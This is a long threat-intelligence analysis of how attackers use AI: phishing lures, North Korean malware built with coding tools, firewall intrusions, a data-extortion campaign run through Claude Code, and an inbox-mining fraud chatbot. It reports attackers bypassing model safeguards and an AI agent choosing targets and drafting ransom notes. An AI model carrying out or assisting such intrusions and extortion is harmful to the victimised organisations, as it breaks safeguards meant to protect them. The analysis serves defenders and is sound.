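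None of the four uses in the March report quite covers this case, because AI helped to disguise the attachment rather than to write a persuasive message. The case is good evidence that attackers have tried the method, but much weaker evidence that it works. Microsoft caught the campaign, partly with its own AI tools, and Hipolito describes no comparison with obfuscation written by hand. Microsoft also couldn't report a disguise that fooled its filters completely.

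Filters can check who sent a message, where its links lead and whether its request makes sense, rather than depend on the features that attackers use AI to change. Heiding and colleagues tested whether models could recognise phishing from the sender's address, subject and text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, most of them AI-written, and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. The detection rate is impressive, but 18 emails are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would be unusable for a company, but it would still have about a 15% chance of passing that test.

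### Onyx Sleet's hundred lures

The most recent case is from Microsoft's October 2026 post on North Korean groups, in which Microsoft wrote that the groups were expanding their use of AI to different degrees. IntelFusions reports that one of them, Onyx Sleet, had left behind more than 100 PDF lures from August and September. The group used these lures, each with details specific to its target, in high-volume phishing against people in South Korea. Creation times in the files' metadata showed that the group had made dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft considered it "highly likely" that the files came from an AI platform.

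Nobody can write dozens of tailored documents in a few minutes, so the timing proves that a computer did most of the work, but not that it used AI. Mail merge, a decades-old feature of office software that copies names and other details from a spreadsheet into a standard letter, could produce a hundred files just as fast. Stronger evidence would be lures that used different arguments and wording for different people, but IntelFusions doesn't mention whether these did. Microsoft had the files and may have had better reasons than the timestamps, so its judgement is plausible, but outsiders can't check it.

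The South Korean security company Genians found a similar clue in the work of Kimsuky, the group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet and had already linked to language models in 2024. The group created two documents at 5:00 in the morning, one on 11 March 2026 and the other on 24 March, and the times differed by only about 40 seconds. A scheduled program would explain this well, but again it needn't contain any AI.

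Codekeeper's *AI-Made Phishing Decoys Are Hiding Malware in Windows Shortcuts* summarises how Genians traced a later set of Kimsuky decoys, from August 2026, to opencode, an open-source AI coding agent. Decoys are harmless-looking documents that distract the victim while malware runs. In nine places the group had left placeholder text where a payment date, a grace period or an interest rate should have been. Codekeeper says that this identified the tool, although a careless person using a template can leave blanks too. The mistakes suggest that phishing written with AI can still contain errors. Kimsuky saved time on writing but apparently didn't proofread the documents. The errors may not have hurt the attack much, since a victim who is reading the decoy has usually opened the malicious file already.

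If Microsoft is right about Onyx Sleet, the group benefits mainly from being able to replace its lures quickly. Security software often blocks known files, but a group that can make dozens of new ones in minutes loses little when that happens. IntelFusions gives no figures for clicks or victims, so the case is evidence of speed and volume but not of better results.

### Did Tycoon2FA use AI?

In the RSAC post, Microsoft goes straight from the 54% figure to Tycoon2FA, the phishing service that Storm-1747 rented out to other criminals. The service specialised in getting around multifactor authentication, where a website requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. The victim clicked a link to what looked like a normal login page. The page passed everything the victim typed, including the code, to the real website and passed the website's replies back.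 The real site then issued a session token, a piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, and the service copied it. With the token, a criminal could use the account without logging in, even after the victim changed the password.

Customers sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month through Storm-1747's operation, which Microsoft links to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. At its peak, it accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked each month. Storm-1747 relied on separate services for email templates, servers, mailing and selling stolen access.

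Microsoft doesn't show that Tycoon2FA involved AI. It only compares the two, writing that AI, like Tycoon2FA, is "making the capabilities of sophisticated actors available to everyone". A reader who has just seen the 54% figure could easily mistake the service for an example of it. Some customers may well have written their lures with a chatbot, but Microsoft doesn't say so, and passing on a victim's login takes only ordinary programming. Tycoon2FA is better evidence that criminals could run phishing on an industrial scale by renting out good tools, with or without AI.

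The service was vulnerable through its web domains, and in March 2026 Microsoft, working with Europol and industry partners, seized 330 of them. In *Email threat landscape*, its review of April to June, Microsoft (2026) reported that phishing linked to the platform had fallen 92% below its earlier average. Attackers adapted, and in the same months Microsoft saw them expand into deceptive approaches on Teams, its workplace chat program, where email filters don't apply.

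## Coral Sleet: malware and attack infrastructure built with AI tools

Malware is harder to produce than a phishing email because it has to run on the victim's computer, get past security software and stay in contact with a server. The March report's main example of attackers using AI for this technical work is Coral Sleet, a North Korean group that Microsoft used to call Storm-1877.

Vlad H., who had tracked Coral Sleet for about three years, said on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the group seeks money and chooses its victims opportunistically. Its abilities and methods used to change little, but in the six months or so before March 2026 its attacks became more numerous and varied. The group would try a new method on real targets, drop it if it failed and expand its use if it worked. Vlad compared this to how a startup operates and attributed the change to the group's use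 of AI at every step.

### OtterCookie and its victims

Microsoft found signs of AI in the code of OtterCookie, a program that steals passwords, files and cryptocurrency and lets its operators run commands on the victim's computer. The usual victims are software developers looking for work. Unlike Jasper Sleet's workers, who pose as job applicants, these attackers pose as recruiters. They offer the developer a well-paid job and ask them to complete a coding test at home. The test is a real software project with hidden malware that starts when the developer runs the project. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026), an investigation for the security company Expel, describes tests in which opening the folder in a popular code editor was enough to start the malware.

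Talos, the threat research team at the networking company Cisco, investigated one such attack from August 2025. Someone at an organisation based in Sri Lanka had installed a doctored copy of Chessfi, an app for betting cryptocurrency on chess games, probably because of a fake job offer. The doctored copy contained OtterCookie combined with an older North Korean program, BeaverTail.

In July 2025, GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, found one operator's notes, which show how often the trick worked. GitLab described them the following February. The operator had listed more than 1,000 people, of whom 209 had replied and 88 had run a malicious project. That is about two in five of those who replied, but roughly four in five of the people listed never did. A more convincing employer might have drawn replies from some of them, while better malware would have made little difference.

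Hutchins found that one group using OtterCookie had stolen cryptocurrency wallets worth as much as $12 million in three months, although some owners may have had hardware security devices that limited their losses.

That group may or may not be Coral Sleet. Several North Korean teams use variants of OtterCookie, and The Hacker News (2025) lists ten names that security companies have given to the activity around it. Hutchins named the group he studied HexagonalRodent because he couldn't tell whether it matched a group anyone else had described. GitLab concluded that separate teams were distributing the malware in parallel with little coordination. Evidence about OtterCookie's users can therefore help judge whether Microsoft's account of Coral Sleet is plausible, but it can't confirm what Coral Sleet did.

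### Writing, testing and rewriting

Malware developers usually have to keep changing their programs, both to fix crashes on some computers and to evade security software that has begun to detect them. Each change used to require someone who understood the failing part. With an AI coding tool, a developer can paste in an error message, get a corrected version and try again straight away. The tool can also rewrite a working part in a different programming language, so that it runs on another system or no longer matches what security software looks for.

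Microsoft writes that Coral Sleet used AI coding tools to generate, refine and reimplement parts of its malware, and that its capabilities grew rapidly as a result. It also reports that the group obtained malicious code by bypassing a model's safeguards.

Neither Microsoft nor Vlad says how many new versions the group produced, or how quickly. Cisco Talos's history of OtterCookie gives at least a baseline. The earliest version, from about September 2024, mainly ran commands for its operators. Its developers later added code to copy the victim's clipboard, send documents and wallet files to a server, and detect the simulated computers on which analysts test malware. By August 2025, it could also record keystrokes and take a screenshot every four seconds. Analysts count five versions over those eleven months, or a new one roughly every three months.

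That was already fairly fast, and it happened before most of the acceleration that Vlad described. A similar count for the following months would test his claim, which the other available figures don't settle. GitLab banned 131 accounts for distributing North Korean malware in 2025, and this activity sped up in the second half of the year but peaked in September. Malpedia's *OtterCookie*, an entry in a malware catalogue run by a German research institute, lists eleven reports on the program from 2026, the latest from September. These reports suggest that OtterCookie remained in use, but their number depends on analysts' attention as well as the attackers' activity.

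A case from September 2025 gives clearer evidence of what the developers wanted from AI. GitLab watched a North Korean developer use ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI coding tool, to improve a program that disguises BeaverTail's code. The developer repeatedly asked the AI to undo the disguise and used the answers to strengthen it. GitLab had not seen the resulting version used against anybody, so the case shows how the method works but not whether it helped.

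Hutchins found a similar practice at HexagonalRodent, whose fake recruiters hid malware in coding tests for job applicants. Some applicants asked AI models to check the tests before running them. The leading models often found the malware easily, and several applicants publicly exposed the fake recruiters. The attackers then began putting their own tests through AI models, probably to find out what would give them away. AI shortened the attackers' cycle of testing and rewriting, but it also helped ordinary job applicants catch malware they might have missed. It helps analysts too, as when Talos used an ordinary tool and a language model to remove most of the disguise from the Chessfi malware.

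How much the models helped is harder to establish. Hutchins writes that HexagonalRodent used generative AI heavily. But OpenAI told Expel that it had found only a small number of accounts and "limited ChatGPT usage rather than sustained or broad malware development activity". Their users mostly asked about subjects with legitimate uses, such as recovering passwords and managing servers. OpenAI said its models had refused or redirected more openly malicious requests, and that it had found no new capabilities in the conversations.

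The two accounts are compatible, though OpenAI has a reason to play down misuse of its product. OpenAI can see only what people ask its own models, and the group also used other companies' tools. According to Help Net Security's *With AI’s help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack*, the group used Cursor to develop new loaders, the small programs that fetch and start the main malware. Cursor's maker blocked the user and contacted other model providers.

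Cisco Talos does not describe OtterCookie calling an AI model while it runs, so copies already on victims' computers would keep stealing data even if its developers lost access to AI.

### Fake companies and other people's servers

Hutchins found that HexagonalRodent had created several fake companies to make its fake recruiters more believable, with websites, job adverts, LinkedIn pages and teams of invented executives, many with AI-generated portraits. The group registered one of the companies as a legal entity in Mexico. Applicants sent their CVs through the company website and received a coding test from a company email address. Hutchins suspected that this worked much better than a message from an unknown recruiter, but it also took much more effort, and one suspicious applicant could ruin it.

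AI reduces that cost. One website for a supposed health technology company distributed OtterCookie and had an AI-generated video of laboratory workers as its background. Hutchins traced the site's images and other files to Anima, an online AI website builder. He did not blame Anima, because it could not have known from the design that the company was fake. Asking for a technology startup's website is as innocent as asking for a CV. Hutchins couldn't confirm that HexagonalRodent owned this particular site.

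Microsoft describes Coral Sleet's sites only in general terms, saying that the group used development platforms to set up "high‑trust web infrastructure" quickly and at scale, for preparing and testing attacks and for command and control. These online services publish a programmer's code as a working website within minutes, so the programmer doesn't have to rent and configure a server. The site also shares the platform's good reputation. A company can safely block an unknown server abroad, but blocking a whole platform would cut its staff off from thousands of legitimate sites.

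In more than 80% of the cases GitLab found in 2025, the attackers kept only a hidden loader on GitLab and stored the malware itself elsewhere. They used at least six legitimate services for this, most often Vercel, a popular platform for publishing websites. If one service removed the malware, they could move it to another.

None of this requires AI. Development platforms were popular before language models could write code, and Microsoft's sentence about them doesn't mention AI. Later in the March report, Microsoft writes that Coral Sleet used agentic AI tools to create fake company websites, set up remote servers, and test and deploy malware. The platforms probably help more than AI in hiding the attacks, while AI reduces the work of building and running the sites.

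Coral Sleet later extended its methods to GitHub, a Microsoft-owned competitor of GitLab. IntelFusions, citing Microsoft's October follow-up, reports that the group had run a workflow since April 2026 to trojanise private GitHub repositories. A repository holds a project's code and its history, and trojanising one means hiding malware in it while the project still looks normal. Microsoft judged it "highly likely" that the group had built this workflow with an AI development platform.

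IntelFusions doesn't say whose repositories these were or how many developers downloaded the altered code. If they belonged to the attackers, the change continues a trend that GitLab saw in 2025, when North Korean operators increasingly used invitation-only private projects, which are harder for outside researchers to find. If they belonged to victims, the attacks were more serious, because colleagues have good reason to trust a project they already work on. AI reportedly helped build the workflow, but the account gives no evidence that a model chose the repositories or the people to attack.

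### Look-alike domains

Attackers often register a domain (the name part of a web address) that resembles a real company's. Microsoft says attackers have automated this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of AI than the language models behind chatbots.

A GAN consists of two models that train against each other. The generator produces domain names, which are unconvincing at first. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated and real names and classifies each as one or the other. Whenever it correctly identifies a generated name, training adjusts the generator to make its next names harder to tell apart from real ones. Training also uses the discriminator's mistakes to improve it. After many rounds, the generated names resemble real ones in features such as their length and the words that companies combine. For a made-up bank called Northfield, the generator might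 produce "northfield-clientservices", which contains no spelling mistake for a customer or filter to notice.

Microsoft says that such names are increasingly hard to recognise with methods that look for fixed patterns, and that attackers can create and replace them rapidly. This description of the technique is plausible, but Microsoft names no group, campaign or domain to support its statement that threat actors "have leveraged" it, and gives no numbers. Microsoft also doesn't say that Coral Sleet used GANs, though a reader could easily assume so because the passage appears just before the one on Coral Sleet's websites.

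Attackers can also create domain names more simply, by swapping two letters in a company's name, adding a word such as "support", or asking a chatbot for a hundred suggestions. Training a GAN is worth the trouble only if its names fool more people or filters than these do, and Microsoft offers no comparison. Filters can also check when a domain was registered, so even a perfect name doesn't hide that the domain is new. The OtterCookie operators on GitLab seem to have had little need for their own domains. GitLab found that they had hosted malware on custom domains at least ten times in 2025 and had used custom email domains in only five cases. Almost 90% of the accounts used Gmail addresses.

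### Signs of AI in the code

In an OtterCookie sample, Microsoft found green check mark emojis for successful requests and red cross emojis for errors. One of the sample's conversational comments (notes in the code that the computer ignores) reads, "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed", which sounds like an AI assistant explaining a shortcut to its user.

Hutchins writes that handwritten malware rarely contains comments, and that the few it does contain tend to be short and full of slang. He adds that typing an emoji on a desktop computer is slow enough to annoy most programmers. *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, also looks for log messages (the lines a program records about its own progress) that all have the same structure and good grammar.

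Microsoft lists three other signs for defenders to look for, but doesn't say it found them in Coral Sleet's code. Models often use long names that restate the obvious. They may also divide a simple program into many reusable parts with unnecessary layers between them, and use different names for the same thing in different places, perhaps because they wrote those places in response to separate requests.

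These features all have other explanations. Several people working on one program will also name things inconsistently, and large companies produce plenty of code with unnecessary layers. Descriptive comments are good practice in ordinary software, and Kaye stressed that not all code with these features comes from AI. She still finds sample code from the internet in malware, recognisable by its unchanged placeholder names. As more public code comes from AI tools, a developer could copy a passage with emojis and tidy comments without using a model.

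Analysts can add signs of AI to the code they publish. Cisco Talos used a language model to give clearer names to the functions and variables in its OtterCookie excerpts, so those names aren't evidence that the attackers used AI. Microsoft presumably knows whether it changed its own sample, but readers often can't tell whether published code has been altered.

The signs are also easy to lose. Compiling a program, or translating it into machine instructions, removes the comments. OtterCookie's developers usually run it through a tool that disguises the code. Hutchins says this tool also removes the comments, along with the original structure. Microsoft published comments, so it must have had a copy that wasn't fully disguised. Analysts are therefore most likely to catch AI use when the developers are careless. A model could still have written all of a sample that lacks these signs.

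Prompts and records of an AI's responses are much stronger evidence. Hutchins found emojis and step-by-step explanations in an early loader for BeaverTail and OtterCookie, but called them "not a smoking gun". He was more confident about two new tools that the group was still developing, because it had accidentally leaked some of the prompts used to make them. GitLab had project records that contained the AI's responses. Microsoft published no prompts or account records for Coral Sleet. The emojis and the comment together make it very likely that AI helped to write this OtterCookie sample, but they don't show how much of it AI wrote.

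### How much of the work does AI do?

Microsoft's March report calls malware writing "operator-driven", while Vlad was certain that attackers already used malware written entirely by AI. The two HexagonalRodent tools whose prompts leaked fit both descriptions. Hutchins described them as entirely "vibe coded", meaning that a person told a model what to build and the model wrote the code.

Elsewhere on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Vlad said that models had become "almost autonomous" in the previous three months, and that a user could give one a goal and let it try different solutions without help. This is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's description of AI as an assistant for debugging and translation. But he was describing what the models could do, and he didn't say that Coral Sleet worked this way. When he said that fully AI-written malware was in use, he didn't name any.

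Other specialists may have seen less malware built with AI. In November 2026, Kaye told Zorz that, to her knowledge, she had not analysed any malware in her current job that was written fully by AI, like VoidLink, which the security company Check Point had disclosed. Her team concentrates on advertising fraud, so she would probably see less of it than someone who tracks North Korea, and she could have analysed some without knowing it, because the signs of AI are so easy to remove. Her answer is still a reason not to assume that such malware had become common.

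Microsoft also says that it has not seen large-scale use of agentic AI, yet it says Coral Sleet used agentic tools in a "fully AI-enabled workflow". Coral Sleet is probably one of the early exceptions, since a single group can use agents throughout its preparations without agentic AI being widespread among attackers. Alternatively, when Microsoft calls agentic use rare, it may mostly mean agents that carry out steps of an attack, whereas Coral Sleet's tools did preparatory work. That explanation fits less well because Microsoft's own examples of agentic use include testing and adapting infrastructure, which is very close to what it says Coral Sleet did.

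A "fully AI-enabled" workflow can use AI at every stage without being fully automated, because people can still decide what to build, check the results and start the next stage. Microsoft's October follow-up supports this reading. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft put Coral Sleet, like Jasper Sleet, in "operationalized", the highest of four categories of AI use, but still considered the operations human-directed.

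GitLab watched North Korean malware teams in 2025 and called their operations unusual for the amount of direct human effort they involved. Operators tried to repair or extend the malware individually, and some left two ways of starting it in the same project, so it could run twice. GitLab took this as evidence that some of them had little technical skill. AI coding tools would help such operators most, and Greg Schlomer, Vlad's colleague, expected these tools to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger North Korean groups. GitLab's observations end in December 2025, so they can't show whether the gap had begun to narrow by the time Microsoft published its report.

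### Recognising the author

Analysts have long worked out who wrote a piece of malware from coding habits, which are hard to hide because programmers hardly notice them. On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Vlad recalled a colleague who could identify a group from how its program listed the outside components it needed. Vlad feared that this kind of attribution was ending. He argued that if a group can change what its malware does and how it looks three times a week, and a model arranges the code, analysts have no human pattern left to recognise.

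The emojis are a clue that a model wrote the code, because models have recognizable styles. But many groups can use the same model, and two unrelated groups that give it similar instructions may end up with code that looks as if one person wrote it. An analyst who relied on style could mistake them for one group, and could also miss a connection between two programs from the same group.

Style was an unreliable way to identify North Korean groups even before AI. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Lazarus Group*, a catalogue entry on the country's best-known hackers, North Korean units frequently share people, malware and servers, and the country reorganises them as its priorities change. GitLab attributed the "extreme diversity in techniques" it saw to the number of people doing manual work. A sudden variety of code could therefore come from an AI model or from many programmers working separately.

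Vlad expected AI to make the other evidence less useful too. He imagined an automated system that researches domain sellers and sets up twenty domains in twenty different ways, so that no pattern connects them. This would make it harder for investigators to identify a group by its favourite suppliers. The rest of an operation would be harder to vary, because somebody has to pay for the servers, control the accounts and collect the stolen data. Hutchins connected one fake company to HexagonalRodent because the group ran the company's website and the group's malware controls on the same server. An AI tool could have rewritten all the website's code without removing that connection.

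## After the break-in: finding, sorting and exploiting stolen data

After malware such as OtterCookie gets an attacker into a computer, the attacker still has to find something worth stealing. They may not know how the company's network is laid out or which machines matter, and the files may be in a language they can't read. Much of the work after a break-in is therefore reading, which language models do quickly.

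In its March report, Microsoft divides this post-compromise activity into seven stages and describes what AI speeds up in each:

- In discovery, AI summarises settings, logs and folder lists and explains unfamiliar systems, so the attacker finds the important machines sooner.
- In lateral movement, it works out which other machines the attacker can reach and which are worth the trouble.
- For persistence, it helps the attacker research ways of keeping access that suit the victim's systems and are unlikely to set off an alarm.
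- For privilege escalation, it searches accounts and permissions for a way to gain wider rights, and explains error messages when an attempt fails.
- In collection, it turns a general aim, such as finding financial records, into specific searches and summarises the results.
- In exfiltration, it picks out the most valuable data, so the attacker can copy less and attract less attention.
- Under impact, it sorts the stolen data by sensitivity, helps to set a ransom and drafts the messages to the victim.

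In most of these uses, the model reads material that the attacker lacks the time or knowledge to read, then ranks the options. Microsoft compares it to an "on‑demand research assistant" and writes that during lateral movement AI speeds up decisions "rather than automating movement itself". The one clear exception is the use of chatbots to deal with extortion victims, where the chatbot does the work itself.

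Microsoft names no group, victim or incident in this part of the report, although CyberScoop attributed the list to North Korean groups. Microsoft also doesn't use the phrase "has observed" here, as it does for many of its findings elsewhere. The list is plausible, but readers have to take it on trust.

Victims rarely see what an attacker asked a chatbot, so the best-documented cases come from organisations that saw the attacker's side of the operation. Amazon found an attacker's server, Anthropic ran the model a criminal was using, and Microsoft investigated and shut down a criminal service.

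### More than 600 firewalls

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a blog post from Amazon's cloud business, describes an attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls what passes between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS thinks the attacker was a financially motivated, Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill.

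The attacker searched for firewalls whose management page was open to the internet and tried common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls. The passwords worked where the owner didn't require multi-factor authentication. They then obtained each firewall's settings file, which contained recoverable passwords and the layout of the network behind it.

The attacker used AI-written scripts to decrypt and organise these files, and another AI-written program to survey each network and list promising targets. They used models from at least two commercial providers. They relied on one for most of the programming and planning, including attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates, and turned to the other when they got stuck inside a particular network. In one case, they submitted the complete layout of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked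 for a plan to reach machines that their own tools couldn't. This request matches Microsoft's description of lateral movement almost exactly.

The attacker still had to carry out the plans, using standard hacking tools. At several organisations, they took over the central system that manages staff accounts and copied its whole password database. They also targeted backup servers. Criminals often do this before a ransomware attack because a victim with working backups has less reason to pay. AWS doesn't report that any ransomware followed.

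The attacker mostly failed against better-defended networks. Their notes record repeated failures because the victim had fixed the flaw, had closed the connection or was running a version that the attack didn't affect. For one victim, the attacker concluded in the notes that the key systems were "well-protected". The models supplied technically accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan, or work out why an attack had failed. They moved on to easier victims instead.

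Microsoft says AI reduces the time and expertise that attackers need after a break-in. AWS writes that the number of custom programs in this campaign would normally suggest a well-resourced development team. AI replaced the expertise needed to write these tools, but the attackers still needed expertise when the tools stopped working.

The count of 600 compromised devices is a poor measure of what AI contributed after the break-in. AWS found clusters of devices that seemed to belong to a single organisation or IT provider. Getting into the devices was also the easiest part of the campaign. The attacker got into about 15 a day, and criminals were using simple scripts to try common passwords on thousands of devices long before language models existed. The number of organisations that lost their password databases would be a better measure, but AWS says only that there were "multiple".

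AWS learned all this because the attacker had left plans, stolen passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. A more careful attacker with the same tools would have left much less evidence.

### The extortion of at least 17 organisations

A criminal whom Anthropic stopped in 2025 gave the model a much larger role. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how this person used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, and it can run commands on a computer as well as suggest them. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

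Ransomware gangs traditionally encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. This criminal didn't encrypt anything, so the threat depended on knowing which stolen documents would do the most damage if made public.

Claude Code first scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones. Inside the victims' networks, it identified the main servers and extracted passwords. It then sorted the stolen data, which included bank details, patient records and documents covered by American arms export rules. It used the victims' financial records to estimate how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances, staff numbers and the regulations a leak might breach. It also drew up "profit plans", which compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

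Most of this appears under "impact" in the March report, including the ransom amounts, the pressure points and the tailored notes. Microsoft doesn't say whether it had this case in mind.

The criminal wanted money and gave Claude Code a standing file of preferred methods, but it is hard to tell how much else the person did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter summary, says that the criminal allowed Claude to make "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take. The full report says that Claude also made decisions about targeting, which Microsoft says people keep for themselves. But it also calls some of Claude's work inside the networks "guidance" and "real-time assistance", which sounds more like advice to someone at a keyboard. Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, went further than either document. According to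 the security news site OODA Loop, he told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

These descriptions differ, and the published examples can't show which is more accurate because Anthropic's staff simulated them. Claude Code's independence most likely varied from step to step. It would have run scans and sorted files by itself while the criminal directed it from one victim to the next, which would still be well beyond research assistance.

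It is also unclear how well the extortion worked, because Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though Anthropic writes elsewhere that some were higher. Its two documents also differ on whether the operation "targeted" the 17 organisations or "potentially" affected them, so some may not have lost any data. The criminal's early attempts to hide the hacking tools from Windows' built-in antivirus software failed, and Claude Code suggested alternatives. Anthropic closed the account the criminal was relying on.

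### A chatbot for reading stolen email

More cases came to light after the March report. Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, cited three at a summit in New Delhi on 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details AI-Enabled Cyberattacks on Cloud Systems and Email* (2026), although the article takes most of the details from Microsoft's written reports.

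Of these, EvilTokens, a criminal service launched in February 2026, had the most victims. It sold access through the messaging app Telegram for $1,500 upfront and $500 a month after that. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*).

EvilTokens also helped its customers break into the inboxes. It supplied phishing templates, and one of its most popular features tricked victims into approving the criminal's login without giving away a password. Its distinguishing feature was a chatbot that customers could use once they were in. It summarised and translated emails, worked out who did what in the organisation and found conversations about money. Customers could use ready-made prompts to identify the "money movers", find supplier invoices and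 get suggestions for whom to impersonate. The chatbot could then draft a message in that person's name.

Microsoft says that EvilTokens cut the time needed to search a victim's mail for an opportunity for fraud from days or weeks to minutes. Suppose a builder's bookkeeper pays a timber merchant every month. A fraudster who learns this from the bookkeeper's mail can pose as the merchant and email new bank details a few days before the next payment, which is far more convincing than an invoice from a stranger.

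The service could evidently sort stolen mail with models that were far from the best available in 2026. Cisco Talos, citing research by the security company Sekoia, describes a chain in which Llama models, which Meta lets anyone download, scored each mailbox for financial exposure. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, translated the emails. The chain then produced three tailored fraud scenarios for each mailbox.

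The service's customers still decided which frauds to attempt. Steven Masada, a lawyer who leads Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, said AI "helped them decide who to target, who to impersonate" and how to get the most money. This was still advice, but customers hardly needed to know what to ask, because the service gave them ready-made prompts and three proposed frauds for each mailbox.

Microsoft's figures are for compromised inboxes, not successful frauds, and they don't show that customers used the chatbot on every inbox. They average little more than one inbox per organisation, so customers seem to have spread their efforts across many organisations. That would make a tool that picks out the promising inboxes more useful.

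The operators' main weakness was that they depended on other companies for web hosting, cloud services and AI. Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a healthcare security non-profit, obtained a US court order. With help from dozens of companies, Microsoft seized 50 websites and disabled about 150 more domains. It announced the operation on 22 September. London police arrested two men, whom Microsoft described as alleged operators, and released them on bail while continuing to investigate.

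### Two attacks on cloud systems

The other two cases involved AI agents, which carry out steps of an attack themselves. In the first, a China-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 took over the identities that ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, used for its cloud applications. One of these applications backed up customers' data and had access to their Microsoft 365 accounts, so the attackers could try to use it to get into those accounts.

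IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) summarises Microsoft's account of a China-aligned group's attacks. The group used ARTEX, a free AI system for penetration tests (practice attacks that organisations commission on themselves), to reach more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, which are individual organisations' separate areas of the service. In several attacks, the group went from choosing an organisation to having privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours.

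IntelFusions also reports 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, enough to try each of the 2,250 tenants once in less than a minute, but ordinary software can match that rate. The three hours are better evidence of what the agents added, because gaining privileged access usually takes a series of decisions as well as many attempts.

"Reached" probably doesn't mean "broke into" in every case. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes Microsoft as writing that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". Microsoft added that the group had gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations", but gave no number. It is less clear how much the group's members did themselves. IntelFusions writes that ARTEX needs little human input, but people may have stepped in more often than the software required.

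Sysdig, a cloud security company, discovered an operation it called JADEPUFFER and in July described it as the first documented case of agentic ransomware. It concluded that a language model had directed the extortion through its stages. Microsoft linked JADEPUFFER to a group it calls Storm-3168. According to EconoTimes, the attackers used stolen software identities (the accounts programs use to log in to other programs) to collect passwords and destroy resources on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

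But Microsoft reported no ransom note, and it couldn't verify whether the attackers had taken any data. Attackers earn nothing from destroying a victim's systems unless they demand money, so either the extortion failed in the attacks Microsoft examined or money was not the aim. EconoTimes gives no number of victims. Destroying systems also falls outside Microsoft's own list, since everything under "impact" in the March report is about using stolen data.

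### Do the cases fit the March report?

The FortiGate campaign closely fits Microsoft's description of AI as a research assistant. The attacker asked AI for plans and tools, and made no progress when the plans failed. EvilTokens also fits, though its chatbot was more proactive than the assistant Microsoft describes.

In the other three cases, the software went further and carried out part of the attack itself. Anthropic had published one of them six months before the March report, so describing AI as a research assistant already left out some of what criminals could do with it. The description may still have been accurate for what most of them did. Microsoft wrote that AI "commonly" plays this role, and a few exceptions don't disprove that.

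Five cases also cannot show whether attackers used agents more often than chatbots. They probably make agents look more common than they were, because an agent moving through a network leaves traces there, but asking a chatbot about an error message does not.

Microsoft's claim that AI adds no fundamentally new behaviour has held up better. Guessing passwords, copying account databases, blackmail and invoice fraud are much older than language models. Storm-0940 was already stealing mail from cloud accounts before it used ARTEX, and in IntelFusions' view, what changed was the pace. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published in November, still uses similar language, naming six groups that abused the system to "accelerate their existing workflows".

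Even when AI only speeds up work that attackers already did, it can change who becomes a victim. Searching the inbox of a dental practice that pays two suppliers a month would once not have been worth a fraudster's time. With a service like EvilTokens, the fraudster can check that inbox along with hundreds of others.

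## Malware that calls a language model, and attacks on AI systems

In the cases described so far, attackers used AI on their own computers. The March report also briefly covers AI-enabled malware, which contacts a model from the victim's computer, and attacks on AI systems. Microsoft treats both as early developments. It relies on other people's research for the malware passage, citing "public reporting", and names no specific program.

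### Why malware would ask a model for code

Antivirus software checks files for signatures, such as distinctive pieces of code from known malware. This works only if analysts have already seen that code. A program that steals documents normally contains the commands for finding and copying them, and a signature can match those commands. An AI-enabled version could contain only a written request for the commands. It would send the request to a model over the internet, receive the commands and run them. The file would have no commands for a signature to match, and the model might write them differently for the next victim.

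The disguise is incomplete because the file still has to contain the request and the code that sends it. It often also contains an API key, a password-like code that identifies a customer of an AI service. Analysts can search for all of these. Security software can also monitor what a program does, and copying a folder of documents to an unknown server looks the same whether a person or a language model wrote the commands.

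Microsoft says latency, reliability and operational risk limit this kind of malware. Latency is the wait for the model's reply. A few seconds hardly matter if the malware makes one request, but they add up if it needs a reply before every step.

Reliability is a bigger problem, because a model can return broken code with no programmer there to fix it. If 95% of replies worked, a program that needed ten good replies in a row would finish about 60% of the time. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises a study in which the security company Palo Alto Networks examined a data-stealing program whose link to an OpenAI model didn't work at all. The researchers called it "AI theater".

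Microsoft doesn't explain what it means by operational risk, but one obvious risk is that the malware depends on someone else's service. The company that runs the model can read the requests and cancel the API key, which could disable every copy of the malware at once. The victim's security staff may also become suspicious if an accounting computer contacts an AI service.

### Which programs attackers have used

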